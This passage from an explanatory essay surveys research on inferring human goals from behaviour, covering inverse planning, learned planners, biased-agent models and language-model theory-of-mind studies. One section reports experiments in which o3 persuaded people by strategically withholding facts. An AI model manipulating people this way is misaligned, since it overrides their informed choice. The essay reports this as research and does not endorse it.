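6. It can then try to revise the survivors, either by switching one to a goal near the agent's current position or by finding where a predicted route went wrong and planning again from there. A standard rule decides whether to keep each change.
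7. It adds up the weights for each goal to get that goal's probability.

Suppose there are three gems and ten hypotheses for each. The agent takes a step that was predicted by six of the red gem's hypotheses, two of the yellow gem's and none of the blue gem's. If hypotheses that predicted wrongly get almost no weight, the probability that the red gem is the goal is now about 75%.

This saves a lot of computation. Standard Bayesian IRL has to calculate the best action in every situation for every possible goal before it can interpret a single step, whereas SIPS plans only as far as it needs to. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the two on four tasks. They also tested a version of Bayesian IRL that was given all the recorded paths beforehand so that it could concentrate its calculations on them, which would be impossible when watching someone live. The table shows how often each program ranked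 the true goal first after three quarters of a path, and its average computing time per step.

| Task | SIPS | Bayesian IRL | Bayesian IRL that saw the paths beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (3 goals) | 67%, 2.6 s | 92%, 0.2 s | 86%, 0.1 s |
| Doors, keys and gems (3 goals) | 74%, 0.9 s | 33%, 154 s | 80%, 7.0 s |
| Spelling words with blocks (5 goals) | 91%, 4.2 s | 56%, 64 s | 96%, 2.1 s |
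| Attacks on computer servers (20 goals) | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6.0 s |

SIPS clearly beat ordinary Bayesian IRL on the three larger tasks, but the last column makes it doubtful that its more human planner was the reason. Once the researchers removed most of the computing problem, the noisily rational observer ranked the right goal first more often than SIPS did on every task, though with lower confidence. In the server task, it gave the true goal a probability of 53% at this stage, compared with 87% for SIPS.

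The human-like planner mattered more when Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the programs with people. Eight participants judged ten paths through the gem puzzle, six of which were inefficient or failed. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with those of SIPS and at 0.51 with those of the Bayesian IRL program that had seen the paths. In one path, the agent collects a key, then goes back because it needs another. At that point, both people and SIPS revised their judgements of which gem it wanted. The IRL program's judgements changed little, because it assumes a noisily rational agent, which often undoes its own steps by accident.

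Eight people is a very small sample, but Alanqary and colleagues later found similar results with larger groups and a planner that could also confuse its goals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested SIPS on paths made by real people. Five participants completed 30 attempts each. Three quarters of the way through each attempt, SIPS identified the right gem 79% of the time and the right word 73% of the time, compared with 33% and 20% for guessing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues didn't report how well human observers could infer the goals from those paths, so these results don't show whether SIPS matched human accuracy.

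### Learning the planner from behaviour

Each of these programs depends on someone correctly guessing what kind of mistakes people make. Shah and colleagues wanted to avoid guessing, so in 2019 they tried to learn the planner instead. They used a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. Its design imitates value iteration, a standard method that calculates how good each square is from the squares around it and repeats this until the values stop changing.

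Researchers can use such a network in two ways. If they know a person's rewards and behaviour, they can adjust the network until it plans as that person does. If they have a trained network and know only the behaviour, they can hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards until its plan matches what the person did.

Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This rules out explanations that invent a new planner for every map, but a person who always did the worst thing for the opposite goal would still fit. So they tried adding one of two further assumptions:

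- **The person is close to optimal.** They first trained the network on a simulated perfect planner, then let it adjust both the planner and the rewards to fit the person's behaviour.
- **Some of the person's rewards are known.** They trained the network on 7,000 maps with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards on 1,000 others.

The simulated people moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. The twelve kinds of people included some who gave in to temptation, some who saw only nearby rewards, and some who were too confident or too cautious about slipping off course. Half of them also acted with random noise. To score each method, the researchers worked out the best plan for the inferred rewards and measured what fraction of the maximum true reward it would collect.

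| What the program assumed about the planner | Average score |
|---|---|
| Learned from maps with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Began as optimal, then adjusted to fit | 86.4% |
| Noisily rational throughout | 79.7% |
| Perfect throughout | 67.0% |
| Learned from scratch along with the rewards | 2.6% |

The bottom row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem in practice. The network that learned from scratch scored near zero, as random guesses about the rewards would, because gains and penalties roughly cancelled out. Yet it was the best at predicting behaviour. When the researchers moved the walls, it predicted 72% of an optimal agent's actions, compared with 64% for the network that began as optimal. A researcher who judged the two by their predictions would therefore have chosen the one that inferred the agent's rewards about as well as chance.

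Learning the planner scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher than assuming noisy rationality. But all the methods in the table used the neural network, which was not a very accurate planner. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with exact calculation and assumed a perfect planner, the score for an optimal agent was 98.1%, about ten points above the learned planners. This version also did well with agents that were biased but not noisy, averaging about 96% across the six noise-free kinds, compared with 87% for the network trained on known rewards. With noisy agents it fell to about 48%, while the trained network reached 92%.

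The grids were an easy test of how well a program handles bias. If a person eventually reaches the best square, the program can identify that square even if its model of how she got there is wrong, and then it only has to go there and stay. Someone who always gives up just short of what she wants would be much harder to interpret.

Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, machines would need some knowledge of human biases as well as data. They expected better neural planners to help. But these would not remove the need for the extra assumptions, each of which is harder to justify for real people than for simulated ones. The researchers point out that people probably have different biases in different tasks, and Shah said on AXRP that it was unrealistic to assume that anyone knows a person's exact rewards.

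Filan suggested that economists sometimes come close to knowing a person's reward function by paying them in lottery tickets. Two tickets are worth exactly twice as much as one to anyone who wants the prize and treats chances consistently. An experimenter would then know the reward function well enough to study the planner. However, many people misjudge probabilities, so even this method assumes something about how they think.

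### What a wrong planner costs

Chan and colleagues measured what happens when a program assumes the wrong bias. They changed parts of the standard planning calculation to produce eight kinds of irrational agent, such as optimists, agents that act as if they control chance events, and agents that look only a few steps ahead. In small random worlds, the program had to infer which of 64 reward functions an agent had.

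An observer who ignored the agent and thought all 64 possibilities equally likely would give the true one a probability of 1.6%. Observers who wrongly assumed noisy rationality could end up giving it even less, because the agent's behaviour made them confident of the wrong answer. Observers who knew the type of bias often did better than those who assumed noisy rationality, even when they were wrong about how strong the bias was. Knowing that an agent was short-sighted also helped, even if the observer had the wrong formula for short-sightedness.

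A biased agent can reveal more about what it wants than a perfectly rational one. Chan and colleagues simulated a driver merging into traffic, with four possible reward functions that differed in how much he cared about speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, so the observer learned almost nothing about which one he had. A driver who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake the car in front if he cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged normally. Watching him gave the observer about as much information as narrowing four possibilities down to two.

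Beth's detour works in the same way. Someone with perfect self-control would walk straight past the doughnuts, and an observer would learn that she prefers the café. Beth goes out of her way to avoid them, so the observer also learns that she finds them tempting.

In the random worlds, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality led to better inference than perfect planning at some strength, though many other strengths made inference worse. Chan and colleagues also point out that benefiting from irrationality requires a precise model of it. This may help explain why people can learn so much from each other's mistakes. An observer who knows from experience how hard it is to start work early can tell how much the deadline matters to a student who starts two days early.

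Hong and colleagues found that small errors in a program's model of a person can cause large errors in the reward function it infers. This matters because no one will ever have a perfect model of another person. In any task with a continuous range of actions, such as turning a steering wheel, and for any set of observations, a person could behave almost exactly as the program assumes and the program could still get their reward function badly wrong.

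To construct such a person, they change his behaviour only at the actions the program recorded. Suppose the program records a driver turning the wheel to one exact angle, and a certain strange desire would make him a billion times more likely than the program's model of him predicts to choose an angle within a trillionth of the wheel's range around that one. The desire would alter his behaviour less than one time in a hundred, so the model would be nearly right. But the program would miss overwhelming evidence that he has the desire.

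Real people are unlikely to be like this, and Hong and colleagues prove a reassuring result for those who aren't. They assume that as a reward increases, an action that has become less likely never becomes more likely again. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making the chocolate better won't lead her to choose vanilla. With a slightly stronger, formal version of this condition,

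average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/*c*) × *D*

where *D* measures how far the person's actual behaviour departs from what the model predicts for someone with her true rewards, and *c* depends on how sharply behaviour responds to rewards. If researchers halve *D*, they halve the largest error that the formula allows.

The guarantee can be very loose. Hong and colleagues give a limit on *D* for a person who is more short-sighted than the program assumes. Suppose she has four possible actions and can earn a reward of at most 1 per step. She multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9 for each step of delay, while the program assumes 0.99. The limit on *D* is then 720. That limit is not useful in this case, because a model that guessed among the four actions would never have a *D* above 1.4.

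Their experiments are more encouraging than the formula. In grid worlds and Lunar Lander, small errors in the observer's model led to only small errors in the inferred reward. This held for agents with false beliefs, short-sighted agents and agents that were still learning the game. The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, trained a program to imitate them, and gradually mixed this imitation into the observer's model. The closer the model came to the people's behaviour, the better the observer inferred where they were trying to land.

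These results fit with those of Chan and colleagues, because assuming that someone is noisily rational is not a small error when she is strongly biased. But neither study shows how researchers would know that their error is small. *D* compares a person's behaviour with what the model predicts given her true rewards, which are what the researchers are trying to find. Hong and colleagues set identifiability aside by assuming that the right model would identify the rewards uniquely. They warn that anyone who relied on their guarantee when its conditions failed could get catastrophically wrong answers without noticing.

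### People who get better with practice

Researchers have recently looked for assumptions that are weaker than near-optimality but still useful. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers someone who starts out bad at a task and improves. Russell, who posed the IRL problem in 1998, co-wrote the paper.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues model the learner in two ways. One learner has no regret in the technical sense, meaning that its average loss compared with following the best fixed strategy from the start shrinks towards zero. The other gradually becomes noisily rational. For each kind, they prove that some methods of inferring the reward come with guarantees, or that no such guarantee is possible.

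The assumption that people improve with experience suits a newcomer to a town who tries several cafés before settling on one. Her early visits are poor evidence of what she likes, so a program that gave every visit equal weight could infer the wrong preferences. But the approach still assumes that people plan well once they have finished learning. People often keep underestimating how long their work will take, even after years of missed deadlines. If a student never got better at this, a program that expected him to improve would have to conclude that he had learned to get what he wanted.

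### What machines can match so far

The best evidence for Shah's second claim comes from the café walks and the gem and word puzzles, where programs with a suitable planner drew much the same conclusions as people, including when someone gave in to temptation or got stuck. But researchers had given the programs a model of how the town or puzzle worked, a short list of possible goals, and the kinds of mistake to allow for. People watching a stranger have to supply all of this themselves.

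Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that people's possible goals are practically endless, and that many goals are only steps towards others. They hope their approach might one day handle problems as complex as writing a research paper. To work out why a student was late with his paper, a program would need to allow for the possibility that he may have underestimated the work, been tempted away from it, misunderstood what the journal wanted or cared more about something else. Several of these could be true at once. Evans and colleagues combined temptation with false beliefs, but none of these programs covers the whole list. Adding more kinds of mistake also gives a program more ways to explain the same behaviour.

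Researchers could narrow the possibilities by studying people whose goals they know. They might pay students well for finishing a task on time, ask each how long it will take, and record how late they finish. The results would show a good deal about how people underestimate work, and a program could use them to infer the goals of students nobody is paying. The program would still have to assume that paid and unpaid students plan in the same way. People seem to make this assumption readily, and they often have the advantage of knowing the student.

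The experiments therefore give some support to Shah's view that IRL's poor performance in 2018 was not permanent. Programs improved when researchers gave them better planners, even imperfect ones. But researchers wrote the most human-like planners by hand, for tasks they already understood. The attempt to learn a planner from behaviour worked only with further assumptions about people, and its gains were modest. To match people outside such tasks, a program would need a much broader knowledge of human error. It might get this from psychology, from experiments with known goals, or from a language model trained on what people have written about themselves.

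## Whether machines that learn from data infer goals as people do

Every program in the last section needed researchers to supply a planner, or extra assumptions from which to learn one. The search for the right planner may be unnecessary if a system can learn the ordinary concept of wanting something from human data, much as it learns the concept of a chair. Language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, readily discuss why a character in a story did something, although nobody gave them a theory of how people plan.

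### Doorknobs and motives

Armstrong argues against this in *anthropomorphisation vs value learning type 1 vs type 2*. He says that people can judge each other's motives because they all have much the same empathy module. They also get similar results when they apply it to themselves, so they mostly agree about what someone wants. He thinks the module is a product of human evolution, not pure logic, because it fails in a characteristic way, leading people to attribute motives to the wind, the stars and the stock market. Weakening it would reduce these errors but cause more errors about people. He expects that aliens would misread our motives however much they knew about us, and that we would misread theirs.

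People infer each other's goals without being able to explain how, and Armstrong concluded that engineers would have to build this ability into machines deliberately. He cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people do without effort, such as seeing and walking, are often the hardest to program. Someone objected that the same argument applies to recognising cats in photographs, yet programs that learn this from examples do it better than any coded by hand. Armstrong accepted that similar methods might learn theory of mind from the right data, but said that what people want would still be underdefined.

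A commenter on Armstrong's post, almost certainly the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, doubted that the concept of motivation needs a special module. (Armstrong's follow-up, *Dehumanisation errors*, credits Byrnes's user name with a response, and the comment discusses dehumanisation.) The commenter compared "motivation" to "doorknob". A child hears the word in ten situations, notices what they have in common and attaches the word to that. Some objects remain borderline, and people reply "what exactly do you mean?" when asked about one.

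Byrnes gives another example, of a new factory worker who shadows a colleague called Alice. Several times a day, Alice says that the big machine is "flooping" and whacks it. No one defines the word, but the worker gradually learns that a flooping machine usually makes a certain noise, has a loose belt and has a gear out of place. Byrnes thinks aliens could learn "wants to take a walk" in the same way, then "wants to braid their hair", and eventually "wants". They would need plenty of unlabelled information about people and a way of modelling the world roughly like ours, but they wouldn't need to share our desires or biases.

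Byrnes agrees that people simulate one another, but he connects this with social emotions. A prison guard who has stopped empathising with the prisoners may feel nothing when they suffer, but can still tell that one of them is trying to escape.

Armstrong replied that doorknobs exist in the world, whereas goals are interpretations we put on agents, and that two very different interpretations can be equally valid. Byrnes saw no conflict with the theorem, because it concerns modelling behaviour as that of an agent with a reward function, and he was proposing to learn a loose category from labelled examples instead.

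I think he is right that the theorem doesn't rule this out, but the labels now supply the assumptions about how behaviour relates to wants that the planner supplied before. One of his ten examples is that if someone in a normal state of mind says "I want to do X", they are probably motivated to do X. The learner takes this assumption from whoever chose the examples. In *Dehumanisation errors*, Armstrong describes a rough "universal human theory of mind" and counts departures from it as errors. A machine that learned this shared way of judging people from enough examples would meet his standard, whether or not it had a module.

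The dispute about building the ability in is therefore partly a question about what training can achieve, and researchers can test that.

### Predicting choices and inferring preferences

*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on two tasks. In the first, the model is given the values of the options and predicts which one a person will choose. In the second, it is given the person's choice and infers what the person likes, which inverts the model of people used in the first task.

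In the first task, the researchers analysed 9,831 choices between gambles, taken from a larger set. For example, a person might choose between $5 for certain and a 50% chance of $12. The gamble is worth $6 on average, so someone who maximised expected winnings would take it, but plenty of people would take the $5. When the researchers asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to reason step by step about what a participant would choose, it nearly always picked the option with the higher average payoff.

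The second task came from a psychology experiment by Jern and colleagues. Observers saw 47 choices between groups of sweets and ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet, X. Suppose a rational observer knows that each sweet is equally likely to be worth 1, 2 or 3 to the chooser, and that she always takes the more valuable group, picking at random in a tie. Before any choice, the observer's estimate of X's value is 2. It rises to 2.44 if the chooser takes X instead of one other sweet, and to 2.8 if she takes X instead of two others together.

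In another version, the items were electric shocks. If each shock is worth −1, −2 or −3, choosing shock X over two others together is very weak evidence of X's value, because two shocks are nearly always worse than one. The estimate of X's value moves only from −2 to −1.92.

The table gives the correlations for GPT-4o when it reasoned step by step.

| Task | GPT-4o and the rational answer | People and the rational answer | GPT-4o and people |
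|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting choices between gambles | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Inferring preferences from choices of sweets | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Inferring preferences from choices of shocks | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

In the first row, the figure for people describes their own choices, and in the other two it describes their inferences about someone else. People choose less rationally than theory recommends, but they assume that others choose rationally when interpreting their choices. GPT-4o also assumes that people choose rationally, so it predicts their choices poorly but interprets choices much as people do. With the shocks, its answers were closer to people's than to the rational answer, and Liu and colleagues suggest that it may share some of people's shortcuts.

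Better models predicted that people would choose more rationally. The correlation between predicted choices and the rational answer was 0.57 for the smallest model and 0.94 for GPT-4o, though GPT-4o's fell to 0.28 without step-by-step reasoning. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead of people's, its predictions were less rational and closer to what people had actually chosen. So the model could represent a less rational chooser but didn't do so when predicting people.

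Liu and colleagues suspect that the training text is partly responsible, because editors remove mistakes and bad reasoning from books and articles. They didn't ask people to predict the same gambles, so the models may be making the same mistake as people. They cite a 2006 study by Faro and Rottenstreich in which people who favoured risk expected others to favour it less than they did, and people who avoided risk expected others to avoid it less. This fits poorly with a pure simulation view, under which people would expect others to share their attitude to risk. It fits better with the idea that people start from their own attitude and then assume that others are a little more sensible.

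These results give Shah's second claim some support, since GPT-4o drew almost the same conclusions as human observers without a hand-written planner. But people are unlikely to make mistakes when choosing between sweets. The chooser can see everything on offer, has no temptation to resist and doesn't have to plan ahead. An observer can do well by assuming she took what she liked, but the same assumption fails for the student who keeps missing deadlines. Human observers dropped it when they watched someone give in to doughnuts or run out of keys in a maze, but Liu and colleagues didn't test whether language models would.

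The models in this study also date from 2024, so current models may not predict people in the same way. Bini, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, report that larger and more advanced models answer questions about preferences more like people, and questions about beliefs more rationally. However, they studied the models' own choices rather than their predictions of people, and their large models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were no newer than those of Liu and colleagues.

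### Games, persuasion and hidden wants

Most tests of theory of mind in language models, like the task of ranking other people's choices on paper, have the model judge people it doesn't interact with. In the best-known test, Sally puts a marble in a basket, someone moves it while she is away, and the model must say where she will look for it. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, point out that anyone who knows that people look for things where they last saw them can answer correctly without attributing a belief to Sally. Language models have often passed such tests and then failed slightly altered versions. Three studies from 2026 therefore had models act on what they inferred.

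In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared 2,099 language-model players with 251 people in two games. In the first, an employee repeatedly decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. People averaged 0.545 points a round and GPT-5 averaged 0.533, not a significant difference. GPT-4.1, an older model, averaged 0.371, but this rose to 0.556 when the researchers told it to predict the employer's move before choosing its own. DeepSeek improved from 0.359 to 0.502 with the same instruction.

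The second game was rock-paper-scissors against computer opponents, some of which tried to anticipate the player's reasoning. GPT-5 scored higher than people against every kind of opponent. As the opponents became more sophisticated, GPT-5 did better and people did slightly worse.

This is impressive, but it isn't goal inference, because everyone in rock-paper-scissors wants to win. In the equation p(R) = π, the rules supply the reward function R and the player has to work out the opponent's planner p, which is the reverse of IRL's usual problem. The results suggest that a language model can learn something about an opponent's planner during play if it already knows the goal. Even this conclusion is tentative, because the players who adapted correctly to their opponents more often did not score significantly higher.

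Moore and colleagues set a task that does depend on finding out what someone wants. A persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. The proposals affect three things, such as the safety of AI systems and the speed of their development, and the target doesn't know four of the nine effects. It will switch to the persuader's proposal if it learns two particular facts, but if it learns everything it will prefer a different one. The persuader therefore has to choose which facts to reveal and which to hold back based on what the target values and already knows.

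In the first experiment, the target of persuasion was a program that updated its choice rationally, answered questions truthfully and never volunteered anything. OpenAI's o3 did extremely well when it could see what the target valued and knew, but no better than chance when it had to find this out. People did moderately well in both conditions. When people took the target's place, o3 persuaded them more successfully than human persuaders did, although the difference was significant only when o3 could see what they valued and knew. Moore and colleagues conclude that a model can persuade through rhetoric without understanding the particular person. A model's success at influencing people is therefore poor evidence that it can infer their goals.

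In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) asked six models to act so that others would form particular beliefs. In a simulated hotel, for example, a model might make one guest believe that the clock is in the cupboard by controlling what the guest sees. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of 600 tasks and was the only model to outperform the human participants, though its success varied more with the setting than theirs did. The comparison is rough because people dragged objects around a screen while the models worked in text, and because the researchers excluded anyone who failed two basic tasks.

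GPT-5's result makes it doubtful that language models have lasting difficulty planning around other minds. It doesn't show that o3's specific failure has gone away, because the model didn't have to discover what the hotel guests wanted. OpenAI released both models in 2025, and stronger ones have appeared since.

### Letting a language model supply the likelihood

Some researchers combine language models with inverse planning. Standard methods were slow in the gem and word puzzles because they had to solve a planning problem for every possible goal to find out how probable an action was. A language model can estimate that probability directly. It can also suggest the possible goals, which researchers previously had to list. AutoToM, a system from 2025, has a language model propose what an agent might believe and want, then uses inverse planning to weigh the proposals. *Modeling Others' Minds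 as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoToM this way and compares it with the paper's own method.

Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, put a language model inside a robot's inverse planning. A person and a robot build a structure from nine coloured pieces. Each has a picture of how it should look from their own side and can't see the other's picture. The robot infers the person's picture as follows:

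1. It considers each picture that the person might have.
2. For each one, a language model describes what someone with that picture would plausibly do next.
3. The language model compares these descriptions with what the person has actually done and rates how well they fit.
4. The robot uses the ratings as probabilities in Bayes' rule and updates its beliefs about the picture.

Suppose two pictures are equally likely at first, and the person puts the red piece on the left. If the language model rates this move at 0.8 for one picture and 0.2 for the other, the robot raises the probability of the first picture to 80%. It then uses that probability to plan its own move, and a separate program checks that the pieces won't overlap or hang in mid-air.

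In a pilot study, teams needed fewer steps and people trusted the robot more with the full system than with a version that left out the inference about the person's picture. The full system also did better than a robot that had learned beforehand through trial and error. The study had only five participants, all graduate students, so it mainly shows that the approach can work.

This system still has a planner, because the language model's unwritten assumptions about how people get from goals to actions determine the ratings. If those assumptions make people too rational, as GPT-4o's did with gambles, the errors carry over to the ratings. The inference about the student, for instance, will depend heavily on how often a willing student is assumed to be late. Replacing a formula with a language model could make this estimate better or worse, and researchers would have to measure which.

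The training data of language models certainly includes writing about the planning fallacy, so the models may give a sensible figure when someone asks about it. But the predictions about monkeys show that a model can have relevant knowledge without applying it.

### Learning scripts and mental states from behaviour

Jha and colleagues suggest that observers often don't need to infer people's goals to predict what they will do. When someone steps into a crosswalk, we apply a script and expect them to keep walking to the other side, wherever they are going and whatever they believe. The researchers' system, ROTE, uses a language model to write many short computer programs that could have produced the behaviour it has observed, then uses Bayes' rule to estimate how likely each program is.

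Each program predicts one action at every step, and ROTE allows a small chance that a different action occurs. Suppose there are five possible actions and this chance is 10%. The observed action then has a probability of 0.9 under a program that predicted it and 0.025 under one that didn't, because the remaining 0.1 is split equally among the other four actions. A single wrong prediction therefore lowers a program's probability by a factor of 36 relative to a program that predicted correctly.

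Jha and colleagues report that ROTE was up to 50% more accurate than competing methods and predicted people's moves in a simple grid world about as well as other people did. If they are right about scripts, some of the everyday success that Perry asked Shah about doesn't come from goal inference either.

A script for the student might be "start two weeks before the deadline, work every day, hand the paper in late". A machine that relied on this script would predict his behavior well, but not whether reminding him to start earlier would help or annoy him.

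In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) keep beliefs and desires but train a neural network to recognise them. Their simulated pedestrians walk among 24 places, such as shops, and may wrongly believe that some are closed. The network uses a pedestrian's past walks to estimate which places she likes and which she thinks are open. It then combines these estimates with the first part of her current walk to predict where she is going.

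Because the estimates are separate, researchers can change one and see how the predictions change. When they set the estimate of a pedestrian's beliefs so that she thought a place was closed, the network predicted that she was less likely to go there, though the effect was not straightforward. When they changed the estimate of her preferences, the predicted destinations shifted towards places that fit the new preferences.

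Suppose a woman who used to visit a café every day has stopped. She may wrongly think it has closed, or she may no longer like coffee. The network treats a change from someone's usual habits as a sign of a false belief, which is reasonable in the simulation because the pedestrians have fixed preferences. It also learned from the simulator's record of what each pedestrian believed and liked. Doering and colleagues say they don't claim that behaviour alone would reveal these beliefs and preferences. Records of real people lack such labels, and researchers who asked people to supply them would again have to trust what people say about themselves.

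### Whether the machine knows a mistake when it sees one

Shah claimed that IRL could in time match people. One could object that language models aren't doing IRL, but this seems minor if the question is whether machines can infer goals as well as people do. A more serious objection is that matching people's answers doesn't show that a machine reaches them in the same way, since, as Sohail and colleagues note, people and language models can make identical choices through different processes. This matters because a system that has learned which answers usually go with which stories may fail when the story is unfamiliar. For familiar cases, though, Shah's claim requires only that machines match people's judgements.

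People can watch someone fail and still see what she was trying to do. This is the most remarkable part of human goal inference, and the part where the evidence for language models is weakest. Researchers could test current models on new versions of the doughnut walks and the gem puzzles, then compare their answers with those of people who saw the same ones. To learn whether the models' answers were also correct, they would again need people whose goals are known.

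If a language model passed these tests, it would have an answer, as most people do, to the question of which behaviour is a mistake. People often write about giving in to temptation, failing to do what they meant to do, and misjudging how long things take. A model that learns from this writing learns their assumptions about what counts as a lapse. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that people must share such assumptions, and text is an obvious place to find them. Learning them from text is an advance on starting with no planner, and it makes Armstrong's view that engineers must put theory of mind in by hand look much less plausible than it once did.

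But the assumptions are harder to examine in a language model. Evans and colleagues programmed hyperbolic discounting into their observer as a formula that anyone could read, object to and change. Nobody can inspect a language model in the same way to find out how late it predicts a conscientious student will be, or why. When people disagree about what counts as a mistake, the model will still give an answer, which may reflect whose writing was most common in its training data or what the people who rated its replies liked to hear.

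Liu and colleagues propose training separate models to match how people behave and what people expect of each other. A machine meant to help the student would need both, to predict accurately how late he is likely to be and to recognise that he would call this a failure. If it couldn't tell, it could ask him. In the hidden version of Moore and colleagues' task, the target would have answered questions truthfully, but o3 still did no better than chance.

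## Why present goals do not fix a utility function for the far future

Suppose researchers solve these problems, and a machine can infer what someone wants as well as her closest friends can, and identify which of her actions were mistakes. It may still be unable to infer what she would want in a world very different from ours, because she may not know either.

This is the basis of Shah's third claim. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he argued that people's experience hasn't trained them to work out what they care about in a world with superintelligent machines. He compared the problem to distributional shift, in which a machine learning system meets conditions unlike those it learned from. Evolution and upbringing have prepared people for the world they know. Even social media, a small change compared with what Shah expects from such machines, has affected people in ways they hadn't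 considered.

### One vote each when people can copy themselves

Shah's example was a future in which minds run as software and people can easily copy themselves. He thought egalitarianism, taken literally, probably implies that every copy gets a vote. One person could then decide every election by making millions of copies. Shah said this seems bad, and that we haven't thought it through.

To make the argument exact, consider a woman who cares about equal votes, and two utility functions that she might have:

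- **U₁, one vote per mind.** Every copy has its own vote.
- **U₂, one vote per original person.** Someone and all his copies share a single vote.

One utility function might give each mind a vote, and another might give each original person a vote. In a city of a million people, a man who made 999,999 copies of himself would have a million votes under the first function, one more than everyone else combined, but still one vote in a million under the second. Where copying is impossible, every mind is an original person, so the two functions rank every outcome the same way.

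An observer who sees some behaviour b updates the odds between them with Bayes' rule:

P(U₁ | b) / P(U₂ | b) = [P(b | U₁) / P(b | U₂)] × [P(U₁) / P(U₂)]

If she never acts with copying in mind, everything she does is equally likely under both functions. The first fraction on the right is then 1, and the odds do not change. An observer who begins 70% sure of U₁ will still be 70% sure after watching her vote, campaign and argue about elections all her life.

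An observer can know exactly how the woman plans and still learn nothing about which of the two functions she has, because the functions differ only in situations that she never meets. This problem is different from that of the student who misses deadlines, where the observer didn't know how the student planned.

The odds could change if she did think about copying. Someone who held U₂ and expected copying to become possible might already be campaigning for a law against extra votes. The observer could also ask her, but her answer might depend on the question. She might say that nobody should lose the vote because of how they came to exist, and also that nobody should be able to win an election by copying himself. Those answers conflict, which most naturally suggests that she hasn't made up her mind.

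A machine that preferred simple explanations might choose U₁, since "one vote per mind" is the shorter rule. It would then let whoever copied himself fastest win elections, without any evidence from her behavior that she wanted this. She might also end up with a rule that isn't on the list, such as banning copying or giving copies a vote after 20 years of living apart. More generally, Shah writes in a January 2019 post, *What is narrow value learning?*, that people haven't yet developed the criteria for judging situations they have never seen.

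### Two meanings of "values"

Shah distinguished two things we could mean by someone's values. They could be a very large, long-term utility function that determines what she would want in any environment. In that case she is badly biased, because she knows only the part that applies to the world she lives in. Or they could be whatever guides her in her present environment. An observer could then infer them fairly well after allowing for her mistakes, but would need a separate account of how they will change.

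Shah called these two perspectives on the same problem, and thought the second was the everyday meaning. In the first sense, the woman already has a view about copied voters but doesn't know what it is, while in the second she has no view yet. Her present behaviour doesn't provide an answer in either case, but the distinction affects what would help. A hidden view can be investigated, but if she has no view, she has to form one. Anyone who doubts that people have a true utility function will prefer the second meaning.

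People also infer each other's wants only for the situation at hand. Someone who sees a colleague searching her desk concludes that she wants her keys, without working out how she would rank every possible future. One commenter in the discussion of Shah's later interview expected machines to match people at this, but was slightly pessimistic about turning such inferences into a utility function over the whole history of the universe. Shah's second and third claims are compatible, because a machine could match people at inferring wants without inferring preferences about the far future.

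### Ambitious and narrow value learning

Christiano draws a similar distinction in Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*. Under the ambitious approach, a machine learns its user's preferences about very long-term outcomes. If she died tomorrow, it could keep pursuing her goals, and if humanity disappeared, it could rebuild the kind of civilisation we would want. Under the narrow approach, it learns her short-term goals, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a bug without causing new ones. It may correct errors that she would recognise as errors, but it doesn't pursue wildly different short-term goals for the sake of her long-term values.

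In *What is narrow value learning?*, Shah defines narrow value learning as producing the behaviour we want in some limited domain, with no expectation that this will carry over to new circumstances. Under his definition, a program that imitates a driver counts, even if it doesn't infer where the driver wants to go. A narrow system can still outperform people, because a supervisor can often judge whether a task was done well even if she couldn't do it herself. Shah says that most IRL research is narrow, so his warning applies mainly to people who hope to use IRL for something more ambitious, as he once did.

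Narrow and ambitious value learning differ in degree. A system that learns what food someone likes is narrow, and one that works out her life goals and helps her achieve them is much broader. A system that behaved well in every possible situation would achieve the aim of ambitious value learning. A designer making a system broader would have no obvious point at which to stop. For example, a program that helps run fair elections may be reliable only until people can copy themselves.

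Christiano raises a serious objection to the narrow approach. Machines will eventually be able to make much better long-term plans than people can, and people will want to use those plans. A machine that has learned only short-term goals, such as keeping an appointment on Tuesday, would be little help with long-term planning. He offers three replies to this objection.

Some goals are useful whatever else people turn out to want. They include staying in control of their AI systems, acquiring resources, and gaining a better understanding of the world and of what they want. A machine could use all its ingenuity to pursue these, and people could decide later what to use the resources for. This suits the question of the copied voters, since leaving it open does very little harm until someone makes a copy. But a reader of Shah's posts on value learning asked whether a machine could weigh different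 resources against each other in a new situation without a rough idea of what they were for. More computing power and more political influence are both useful, but how much of one is worth giving up for the other depends on the goal.

Christiano's second reply is that a machine could help people to think better without knowing where their thinking will lead. It can point out when the woman forgets an argument or contradicts herself while considering copied voters, because she doesn't want to make such mistakes. His third reply is that people with good assistants might be able to make and carry out very sophisticated plans themselves, even if each assistant only helps with short-term goals. Christiano expects narrow value learning to make even superintelligent systems considerably easier to control, though he says that nobody yet understands the relationship very well.

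### Working out what someone would want

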